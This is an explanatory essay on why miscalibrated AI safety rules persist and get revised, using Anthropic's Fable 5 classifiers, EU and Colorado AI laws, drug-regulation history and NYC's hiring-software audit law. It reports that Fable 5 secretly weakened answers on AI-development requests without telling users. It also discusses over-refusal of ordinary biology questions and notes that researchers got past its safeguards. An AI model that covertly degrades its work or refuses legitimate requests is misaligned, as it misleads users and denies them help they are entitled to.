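# Why AI safety rules that miss their aim persist, and how they get revised

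## What it means for a safety rule to be miscalibrated

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, with a filter meant to keep it from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The filter also caught ordinary biology questions, so people who asked about a lab result, a symptom or a point from a biology course often got their answer from a less capable model. Anthropic set out to reduce this problem two months later in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

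A safety rule is any measure meant to prevent harm from AI, whether it is a safeguard in a company's product, a company policy or a law. It is miscalibrated when its effects differ from its purpose because it stops too much, too little or the wrong things. The people who make such rules often know about the errors. For example, Anthropic deliberately blocked nearly all biology and expected complaints. Some errors last for days and others for years, partly depending on whether the rule is in a product, a policy or a law.

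### Where safety rules live and who can change them

Some rules exist only in the model's trained behaviour. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests on its own, the procedure that Xue, Qi and colleagues examined in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026). Companies may also write down the behaviour they are training towards, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does in its public Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from many departments approves it. Changing the model is harder than editing the text. OpenAI tries to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and it concedes that training can lag behind the text, miss rare situations or teach behaviour that contradicts it. Engineers cannot delete a trained refusal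 as they would a line of text, so changing it usually means more training.

A classifier, a smaller AI system separate from the main model that judges whether a request or an answer falls under a safety rule, is easier to replace. When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request, a less capable Claude model normally handles it instead, an arrangement called a fallback. Anthropic's safety staff can retrain a classifier in weeks without changing the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cybersecurity classifier that the company trained in under three weeks, working with the US government, after outside researchers found a way around the old one.

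Company policies are a level above the product, and the most formal is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. The first version of the policy dates from September 2023, and the second followed thirteen months later. In 2026, five versions took effect between late February and early July. A company that can fix a voluntary rule this quickly can also weaken it just as quickly.

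Laws take longer because a legislature has to agree. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes these as the first formal amendments to the Act. In the US, Colorado took about two years to make a similar revision. Its governor signed a broad AI law in May 2024, the state postponed the start date from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 a new act replaced the old framework before its duties had applied. The new start date is January 2027, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

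Governments can move much faster when no vote is needed. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, which had launched three days earlier, and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The order took effect at once, and the government lifted it on 30 June.

### False positives, false negatives and collateral harm

A rule that sorts requests can block a harmless request or activity, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. Researchers call it over-refusal when the model itself refuses a harmless request. Fixing over-refusal is different from fixing a separate classifier that blocks harmless requests, so it helps to distinguish the two.

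Whether a block counts as an error depends on what counts as harmless. Anthropic defines both errors by scope, so a false positive occurs when a classifier fires on content outside the area it is supposed to cover. Fable 5's biology classifier covers toxicology and virology because work in those fields is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. By Anthropic's definition, the classifier is working correctly when it blocks a toxicologist developing an antidote, but for the toxicologist, a harmless request went unanswered. This difference is large enough to change how a headline figure reads. Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, but the company said in the same announcement that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

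Better text analysis cannot eliminate every classifier error. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may type the same sentence, and any decision the classifier makes about it will be wrong for one of them. Telling them apart requires information about the person that the request does not contain.

Collateral harm is the harm a safety rule does to people it was not aimed at. Much of it comes from false positives, but it can also come from what people have to do to comply. The June export controls required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody, Americans included. Collateral harm can also be a small charge. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that customers pay for certain requests that the biology classifier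 blocks before any answer begins, a charge intended to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. According to the same page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so words the user never typed can set off a block.

Counting only one kind of error is a misleading way to judge a rule, because a model can avoid all false negatives by refusing everything, or all false positives by refusing nothing. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models, therefore measures over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests together.

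### Too broad, too weak, or aimed at the wrong thing

The simplest failure is a rule that is too broad. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to answer "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

A rule can also be too weak, sometimes because it stayed the same while the models it covers became more capable. For some time, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, it said it was no longer certain that this was enough, because newer models could do more real scientific work and well-resourced attackers might want their help.

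The third failure, a rule aimed at the wrong thing, is harder to spot. Trained refusals are prone to it because a model can learn to react to phrasing instead of the danger its developers had in mind. Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for the cues in training data that set off a refusal. Some of those cues are harmful, but others are harmless wording that happened to appear in the same examples, and the model learns to refuse on both. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces part of the problem to the answers used in training. It splits each answer into a stock refusal statement and the reason given for refusing, and finds that the statement itself contributes significantly to false refusals.

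Written policies miss their aim in much the same way. An early version of Anthropic's scaling policy called for a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months, so that the company would know what they could do. The company later found that this schedule pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and changed the interval to six months.

One measure can be too broad and too weak at once. The 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 or 2028. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, it also added bans, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. Legislators loosened one part of the law and tightened another, so calling the original "too strict" would describe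 only part of it.

### A costly rule may still be the right one

A rule is not miscalibrated just because it has drawbacks. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, states that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", but adds that it is sometimes justified despite its drawbacks. It is hard to tell when this is the case.

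Arguments about whether a safety rule is miscalibrated tend to confuse two comparisons. The first compares the rule with having no rule. Let H₀ be the expected harm without the rule, H the harm that remains with it, and C the collateral harm it causes. The rule is worth having if H₀ − H is greater than C. The second compares the rule with a better one. If some workable alternative leaves harm H′ and causes collateral harm C′, and H′ + C′ is smaller than H + C, then the existing rule is blocking or allowing things that its purpose does not require. A miscalibrated rule can easily pass the first test and still fail the second. A rule that causes a lot of collateral harm is still well calibrated if no workable alternative would give the same protection with less.

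Anthropic defends the June biology filter by saying that its classifier was crude and that refining it before launch would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. If that is right, the filter may have been the best rule available on 9 June and stopped being the best once a narrower classifier existed. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the company could have had the narrower classifier ready sooner.

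Nobody can put exact numbers on H and C for a weapons filter, but three kinds of evidence narrow the range.

Evidence about how much harm a rule prevents is the weakest kind, because an attack that never happened leaves no record. Rule-makers rely instead on tests of what the model could do for an attacker. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. In one test, models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a harmless task related to the dangerous one. These findings support having some rule, but they don't show that it has to cover questions about lab results.

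The harm a rule causes is easier to measure, but an average can hide it. At launch Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. When nearly every biology question triggers the filter, though, a biology student bears more of the burden than an accountant. A fallback does less harm than a refusal, because the student still gets an answer from a weaker model, and for a simple question that answer may be about as good as Fable 5's.

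Whether a rule is miscalibrated also depends on what would have happened without it, as the June export controls illustrate. They followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results hold, blocking that behaviour in Fable 5 does little to hinder an attacker, who can use another model. Anthropic still added a classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

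Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, since its product was off the market at the time. Still, the comparison is the right one to make, and outsiders with access to the same models could repeat it. The answer can also change over time, because a block on something only one model can do protects a good deal in the month of release but less once weaker or rival models can do it too.

### From setting a rule to correcting it

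Safety rules go through roughly the same stages. One person sets the rule, and often someone else finds its errors. The rule-maker admits the errors or stays quiet, and then can correct the rule, exempt some people from it, let it expire, or keep it.

Anthropic agreed within two days to change another of Fable 5's restrictions. A paragraph in the 319-page system card, the safety document published with the model, disclosed that Fable 5 would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without notifying users when it did so. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers and developers were objecting on social media within hours of the release. By 11 June Anthropic had told WIRED that "we made the wrong tradeoff" and that it would make the safeguard visible. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the software developer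 Simon Willison quoted the statement and welcomed the change, but thought the company should drop the whole category of refusals. Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the restriction, and its help page in the autumn still listed a narrow set of AI development tasks among the blocked topics.

An exemption keeps the general rule but excuses particular people from it. The usual form is a verified-access programme, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and work the company has checked. Anthropic runs one for life scientists. Expiry has to be arranged in advance, through a sunset clause that ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. A review clause is weaker, since it requires the rule to be reconsidered by a set date but leaves it in force meanwhile.

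A developer may keep a rule deliberately, after reviewing it. In August, Anthropic reviewed its biology filter and began allowing many more everyday questions, but it kept blocking dual-use research and gave its reasons. A rule can also stay in force because nobody has reviewed it, and the two cases look the same to a person whose request is blocked.

Rule-makers sometimes admit problems with a rule when they adopt it. Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" on the day it launched them. Colorado's governor expressed "reservations" when he signed the state's 2024 AI law, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend that law failed in 2025, and the rewrite passed only in May 2026.

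## Why safeguards are set to block too much at first

Anthropic knew before launch that Fable 5's biology filter would block harmless questions. Releasing such a filter can make sense if one missed attack does far more harm than one wrongful block. A short calculation gives the point at which blocking prevents more harm than it causes.

### The blocking threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. (H now refers to a single request, whereas earlier it stood for all the harm that remains under a rule.) Answering has an expected cost of pH, since the answer does damage only if the request is harmful. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, since it hurts only a harmless user. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

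pH > (1 − p)B, or, rearranged, p > B/(B + H).

Let H be the damage from allowing a harmful request and B the damage from blocking a harmless one. If the two are equal, the developer should block only requests that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If H is 20 times B, that threshold falls to just under 5%. If H is a million times B, a one-in-a-million chance of harm is enough to justify blocking.

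Only the ratio of the two harms matters. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies a similar rule to planted documents that might mislead an AI system. It calls this ratio "a governance input", meaning the people in charge have to choose it. Its illustrative ratios run from 1 to 20, but the ratio for a weapons filter could be far higher.

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues reach much the same rule without algebra. They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best reply to all of them. They write that some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. Claude can help with other tasks even if most of the people asking intend harm, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high.

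The rule's weak point is p, the estimated probability that an item is harmful. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* assumes that a filter's scores match real probabilities, and says this is the assumption that fails, because developers calibrate a filter at one rate of harmful items and then use it at another. Legitimate research can also look dangerous, as in Anthropic's example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

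### What counts as harm, and what a block costs

H should include only the harm that a block prevents, so H is small when the person can easily get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic applies this idea in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could find Log4Shell. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak gets the lowest rating. By the same reasoning, Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but would prefer to let it find those they can.

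On this view, some of Fable 5's early blocks made no sense when judged one at a time. The day after launch, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and was switched to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Textbooks answer that question, so H is practically zero. But a developer can't apply the formula perfectly to each request. It has to choose among the classifiers it can build, and a crude one may block harmless questions along with dangerous ones.

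Falling back to a weaker model lowers B, because that model usually answers. In a small test in June, an anonymous tester, seconds0, gave 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. It blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, while Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, blocked none.

But lowering B also lowers the threshold. If a fallback makes a wrongful block a tenth as bad as a refusal, the developer can justify blocking more requests, at about a tenth of the suspicion. A fallback also reduces H, since an attacker still gets the weaker model's answer and loses only the extra help that Fable 5 would have given.

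Falling back to a weaker model still has drawbacks. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and Anthropic warns that the original request may then trigger the filter again. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get no automatic fallback unless they set one up. The weaker model may also be inadequate for researchers who need capabilities that only Fable 5 has.

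### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and the developer can choose between two filters. The numbers here are invented.

| | Wide filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions caught | 99 | 95 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 1 | 5 |
| Share of harmless sessions flagged | 4% | 0.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | about 400,000 | about 60,000 |

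The wide filter catches four more malicious sessions and blocks about 340,000 more harmless ones. It is worth keeping only if missing one malicious session does more harm than blocking about 85,000 harmless ones.

The wide filter compares much better with no filter than with the narrow one, because measured against no filter it makes only about 4,000 wrongful blocks for each malicious session it catches. If missing a malicious session does as much harm as 20,000 wrongful blocks, the wide filter is far better than no filter but worse than the narrow one. If it does as much harm as a million, the wide filter is the best of the three options.

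The answer also depends on the number of malicious sessions. If there are 10 instead of 100, and the catch rates stay the same, the break-even point rises from 85,000 wrongful blocks to 850,000.

Nearly every session that either filter flags is harmless. Only about one in 4,000 sessions flagged by the wide filter is malicious, but on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless sessions, about 96% of its flags would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that misuse is far more common in benchmarks than in real use, so a good score is weak evidence of how a filter will perform once people are using it.

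Real filters can face a harsher trade-off than these invented ones. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared the content moderation model of that name with several others, setting each to flag at most 5% of safe items. Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and the runner-up caught 66.1%. A DeepSeek model nearly matched Iris on a standard accuracy measure but caught only 46.6% under the 5% limit. These figures cover many kinds of harmful content, so they don't show how well a specialised weapons filter would do. But they suggest that a developer who wants to catch nearly everything may have to flag much more than 5% of harmless requests.

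*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found a similar problem in probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity. The main probes it tested blocked most of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Other classifiers in the study blocked fewer of these but missed many harmful requests. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter for Fable 5 also starts with a probe, but a second classifier checks whatever the probe flags before the system blocks anything.

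Anthropic faced a choice similar to the invented one with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In his post *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reported the company's claim that the new model's filters would trigger 85% less often. He called this "a great trade" for anyone who could accept catching 99% of harmful requests instead of 100%, and wondered why Anthropic couldn't do the same for Fable. One possible reason is that Fable 5 is more dangerous in the wrong hands, so each missed request would do more harm.

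### The safety margin

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic explained that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. If requests were ranked from clearly safe to clearly harmful and the cutoff were placed exactly where the harmful ones begin, the classifier would misjudge some harmful requests and let them through. Moving the cutoff towards the safe end catches more of these, but it also blocks the harmless requests between the new cutoff and the old one. The margin also gives some protection against evasion, because a user who gets slightly past the cutoff usually reaches only low-risk material.

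In cybersecurity, the margin includes much of what Anthropic calls low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or testing encryption protocols for research. The company expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. Some plainly harmless work, such as debugging, can also fall inside the margin.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The underlying model was better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so failing to block a harmful request could do more damage. In April, the company had given an earlier model of this class only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, saying that a general release would have to wait for stronger safeguards. A large margin let it offer the model's other abilities to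 everyone. Anthropic acknowledged that the extra false positives would frustrate users.

If H grows as models become more capable, the threshold falls, and the margin has to widen unless the classifier improves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which followed in September, reports that the company chose a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger cybersecurity skills. The safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic had updated the classifiers and decided to allow source-code vulnerability searches, which are more useful to defenders than to attackers.

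### Releasing early or waiting for a precise filter

A precise filter takes longer to build than a crude one, because staff have to work out which harmless uses to exempt and then check that the filter still catches the harmful ones. Anthropic says in the Fable 5 system card that it put the classifiers' robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and left precision for later. It narrowed the biology filter only in August.

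The main argument for this choice is that most users gained. A programmer or an accountant got the new model in June instead of weeks or months later. Biologists were hardly worse off, since a delay would also have left them using Opus 4.8. Releasing early also helps the company learn which harmless requests its filter catches. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives.

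Even some critics of the launch accepted its visible biology and cybersecurity filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* objected to the restrictions on AI development but described these filters as frustrating and "intellectually consistent".

The main argument against blocking too much at first is that a small group bore nearly all the burden. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collected results from independent testers. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

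An early release also shifts the burden of an imprecise filter from the company to the users it blocks. Anthropic would have lost sales if it had delayed the launch until the filter was ready, but it was able to sell the model while those users waited. Anthropic says that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch, and expanding the team earlier might have reduced the problem.

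The other objection is that the case for a broad filter depends on H, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's estimate of it. To measure H, they would need access to the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic gives that only to selected partners. Anthropic ran most of the safety tests itself, though it brought in outside experts for some.

The results in Anthropic's (2026) system card are mixed. In one exercise, six biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists. The teams finished in 16 hours, while graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In another trial, five teams worked on scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high help from the model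 at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons was low, though higher than for any previous model and "with significant uncertainty". The trials are good evidence that the model can help skilled people. But estimating H requires knowing how much one answered request adds to the chance that an attack succeeds, and the trials are too small and too unlike a real attack to show that.

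When H is much larger than B, the threshold is almost exactly B/H, so a company that overestimates H a thousandfold will block at a thousandth of the right level of suspicion. Outsiders can't check the filter's performance either, because in August Anthropic gave no rate for harmful requests missed, before or after the change. Without those rates, they can't work out Fable 5's equivalent of the 85,000 wrongful blocks in the invented example.

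## Why rules stay in place after their costs are known

Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter two months after launching it, but other rules stay in place for years after researchers have documented the problems they cause. Some become harder to change the longer they last, which is called entrenchment. Most explanations for why rules persist come from research on drug regulation, chemical regulation and public administration that long predates AI safety rules. They apply both to rules that protect too little and to rules that block too much.

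### Victims nobody can name

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that harms people or by keeping a good drug off the market. Patients injured by an approved drug can go to the newspapers or testify before Congress. When a patient dies of a disease because a drug came late, the family usually never learns that a treatment was on its way. Regulators therefore hear a lot about drugs they should have stopped but very little about drugs they should have let through.

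In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm from new drugs not reaching the market. He studied the 1962 amendments to US drug law, which Congress passed after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad. The amendments required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year based on new chemical compounds between 1951 and 1962, and 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Other new drugs, such as new combinations of existing compounds, fell from 298 a year to 94.

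Peltzman concluded that the amendments had not reduced the incidence of ineffective drugs, which suggests that the drop in new drugs was not just a loss of useless ones. *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in Reason magazine, reported his estimates that the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug and had a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

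Other economists questioned the analysis, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in a formal comment, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Drug research might have slowed down even without the amendments. Economists later used Britain as a control and found that research had become less productive there too, though the American decline was steeper. Peltzman also judged the value of drugs largely from what people bought, which is a poor guide if doctors and patients can't tell which drugs work. The fall in new drugs is well established, but how much of it the amendments caused, and how much harm it did, is much less certain. Officials were not eager to find out, and a 1977 essay hosted by the Cato Institute describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that the policy community gave to attempts to evaluate the 1962 rules.

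AI safeguards differ from drug approval in that a blocked user often knows about the block and can post a screenshot within minutes. Peltzman's argument therefore applies better to people affected indirectly, such as a patient who would have benefited from a biologist's work but can't complain that a filter blocked the biologist's question. If the argument is right, companies will fix the blocks that annoy their users and undercount the losses to everyone else.

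### Blame and public alarm

Officials also have personal reasons to leave a rule alone. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood argued that people in government often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because the public reacts more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. He described three ways they avoid blame: managing how events look, handing responsibility to someone else, and choosing policies that are easy to defend. Keeping an existing rule is easy to defend because an official can point to the people who wrote it, whereas loosening it may mean having to answer for the next disaster.

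Hood's cases show that officials behave this way, but not how many bad rules stay in place because of it. If his argument applies to AI, few managers will want to loosen a weapons filter without test results, outside experts or a committee to support the decision. But blame can also speed up a correction when the rule itself becomes the scandal, as when Anthropic reversed course within two days over Fable 5's secretly weakened answers.

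Public alarm can make loosening a rule even riskier for an official. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how such alarm can reinforce itself. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example, so discussion of a vivid case makes the danger seem more likely, which leads to more discussion. Some people join in because they take others' concern as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid looking indifferent to the victims. Activists, companies and politicians can start or steer the process for their own ends.

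One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump. They argued that alarm there went well beyond the evidence of harm and helped produce the 1980 federal law on cleaning up toxic sites. As remedies, they proposed better insulating civil servants from mass demands for new regulation and giving the public an accessible scientific database on risks.

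Their theory is better at explaining why a rule passes than why it lasts, since public attention usually moves on. But a rule can stay in place after the alarm fades if nobody wants to be seen repealing it. For AI, the theory predicts that rules passed after a frightening incident will be broader than the evidence supports, and that loosening them will be hardest while people still remember the incident.

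The public hears frightening claims about AI. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI and could go extinct, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Such testimony can set off a cascade whether or not it is right, so knowing how a belief spread does not settle whether it is true. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns of this kind sometimes do good.

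### Slow procedures

Changing a rule can take years, even when an official wants to change it. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), by the legal scholar Thomas McGarity, describes this problem in US federal agencies. Agencies originally made rules by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and issuing a final version. Over time, courts examined agencies' reasoning more closely, and presidents and Congress demanded more analysis. Agencies responded by writing longer justifications, making fewer rules and avoiding changes to old ones, since reopening a rule meant repeating the whole process.

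Repealing a rule goes through the same process as making one. In 1981 the US road safety agency dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not adequately justified its decision. Such delays keep bad rules in place, but they also protect good rules from hasty repeal.

Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined decades of federal rulemaking in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) and found fairly weak evidence that agencies had slowed down much. On McGarity's account, governments will often prefer to postpone an AI rule, reinterpret it or enforce it lightly rather than rewrite it. Both Colorado and the EU have postponed duties in their AI laws.

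### People who have paid for the rule

Some people lose money if a rule is repealed. Gordon Tullock's *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) explains why this can happen even when the rule no longer makes anyone rich. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, so a taxi licence becomes valuable. The first owners profit. Later drivers pay the full market price for a licence and earn only an ordinary living, but they would lose their investment if the city lifted the limit. They will therefore defend the limit even if it leaves the city worse off overall.

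Spending on compliance can also keep a rule in place. A company that has already paid for audits, staff and software may want its competitors to have to pay too. Auditors, consultants and law firms would lose business if the rule were dropped.

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some hiring software, created a small market for compliance services. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, which built software to help employers comply with the law. Their 2025 paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists several problems with the law, and they want to help other cities and states write similar laws without its limitations. In a consultancy's blog post, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt tell employers to prepare for stronger enforcement.

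These examples are weak evidence that commercial interests keep the law in place, because people who work with a law every day know its faults well and may sincerely think it is worth repairing. But their advice is consistent with Tullock's argument, which implies that firms selling AI compliance will support fixing or extending a flawed rule much more readily than abolishing it.

### Harm that never happened

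When a safety rule works well, little goes wrong, so it is hard to tell whether the rule was needed. The same was true of the work done before 2000 to correct software that stored years as two digits. Engineers spent years on it, little went wrong on 1 January, and people have argued ever since about whether the work prevented a disaster or was mostly unnecessary.

A record without successful attacks can be weak evidence about whether a danger is real, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is, there would be one successful attack a year on average without a rule, and the rule would stop 95% of them. If it isn't, there would be none either way. With the rule in place, the chance of a year without a successful attack is e^(−0.05), or about 95%, if the danger is real, and 100% if it isn't. One such year therefore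 lowers the person's estimate only from 50% to about 49%.

| What happens | Estimated chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 50% |
| One quiet year with the rule | 49% |
| Ten quiet years with the rule | 38% |
| One quiet year without the rule | 27% |

At these rates, it would take 20 years without an attack under the rule to learn as much as from one year without an attack and without the rule. If the rule stopped 99% of attacks, it would take 100 years. The record is therefore weak evidence on whether the rule is working, as its supporters can say, or was never needed, as its opponents can say.

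When a danger is rare, a useless rule can stay in place for a long time because it looks as successful as a good one. The absence of a biological attack therefore won't settle whether Fable 5's filter is too strict. Other evidence could help, such as records of serious attempts that the filter blocked, tests of the unprotected model, or experience with equally capable models that have weaker filters.

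### When a costly rule should stay

Keeping a rule despite its known drawbacks is sometimes the right decision. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the basic reason in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Waiting has value when a decision can't be undone and better information is coming. For example, a government can postpone a dam and still build it later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it.

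Suppose a rule causes a loss of 10 units a year and would be needed for at most ten years. There is a 1% chance that the danger it guards against is real, in which case lifting the rule causes a permanent loss of 5,000 units. Keeping the rule for all ten years would lose 100 units. Lifting it now has an expected loss of 1% of 5,000, or 50 units, so lifting it looks better.

Suppose a year of research would show for certain whether the danger is real. Keeping the rule for that year costs 10. There is a 1% chance that it then has to stay for nine more years at a cost of 90, which adds 0.9. The total is 10.9, much less than the 50 for lifting it immediately, so a rule can be well worth keeping for a year of research even if it isn't worth keeping for ten years.

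This argument is strong for AI because some mistakes would be permanent. A company can loosen a filter next month if it turns out to be too strict, but it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen after someone has copied them, or recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. Evidence is also often limited because nobody can run a realistic trial of a biological attack. AI companies sometimes switch on safeguards because they can't rule out a danger, and on this view they don't need to prove the danger first.

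The main reply is that caution can also do permanent harm. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that nobody can take precautions against every risk, because precautions create risks of their own. A patient's death while waiting for a treatment is also irreversible. So irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether caution is justified, and the relative size of the two harms still matters.

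The argument also depends on somebody doing the research. If the year passes without anyone learning anything, the choice is unchanged and the rule has cost another 10 units. In the example, waiting a year and then lifting the rule anyway costs 60, more than lifting it at the start. A company or government that keeps a costly rule because the evidence is thin should be able to say what evidence it is collecting and when it will reconsider the rule.

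### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 is still in force, although it has produced a good deal of evidence of its own weaknesses. The law and its regulations (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, 2021) cover automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) held two rounds of public comment and postponed the law twice before it began enforcement in July 2023.

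The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

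It also lets employers decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So of two employers using the same software, only one may need an audit.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested what a job seeker could find a few months after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, a random sample drawn mostly from companies that hired Cornell graduates. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers in case the search had missed something.

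| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents, but this doesn't show how many of the others broke the law. An employer with no audit online might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies, and employers of less-educated workers may behave differently.

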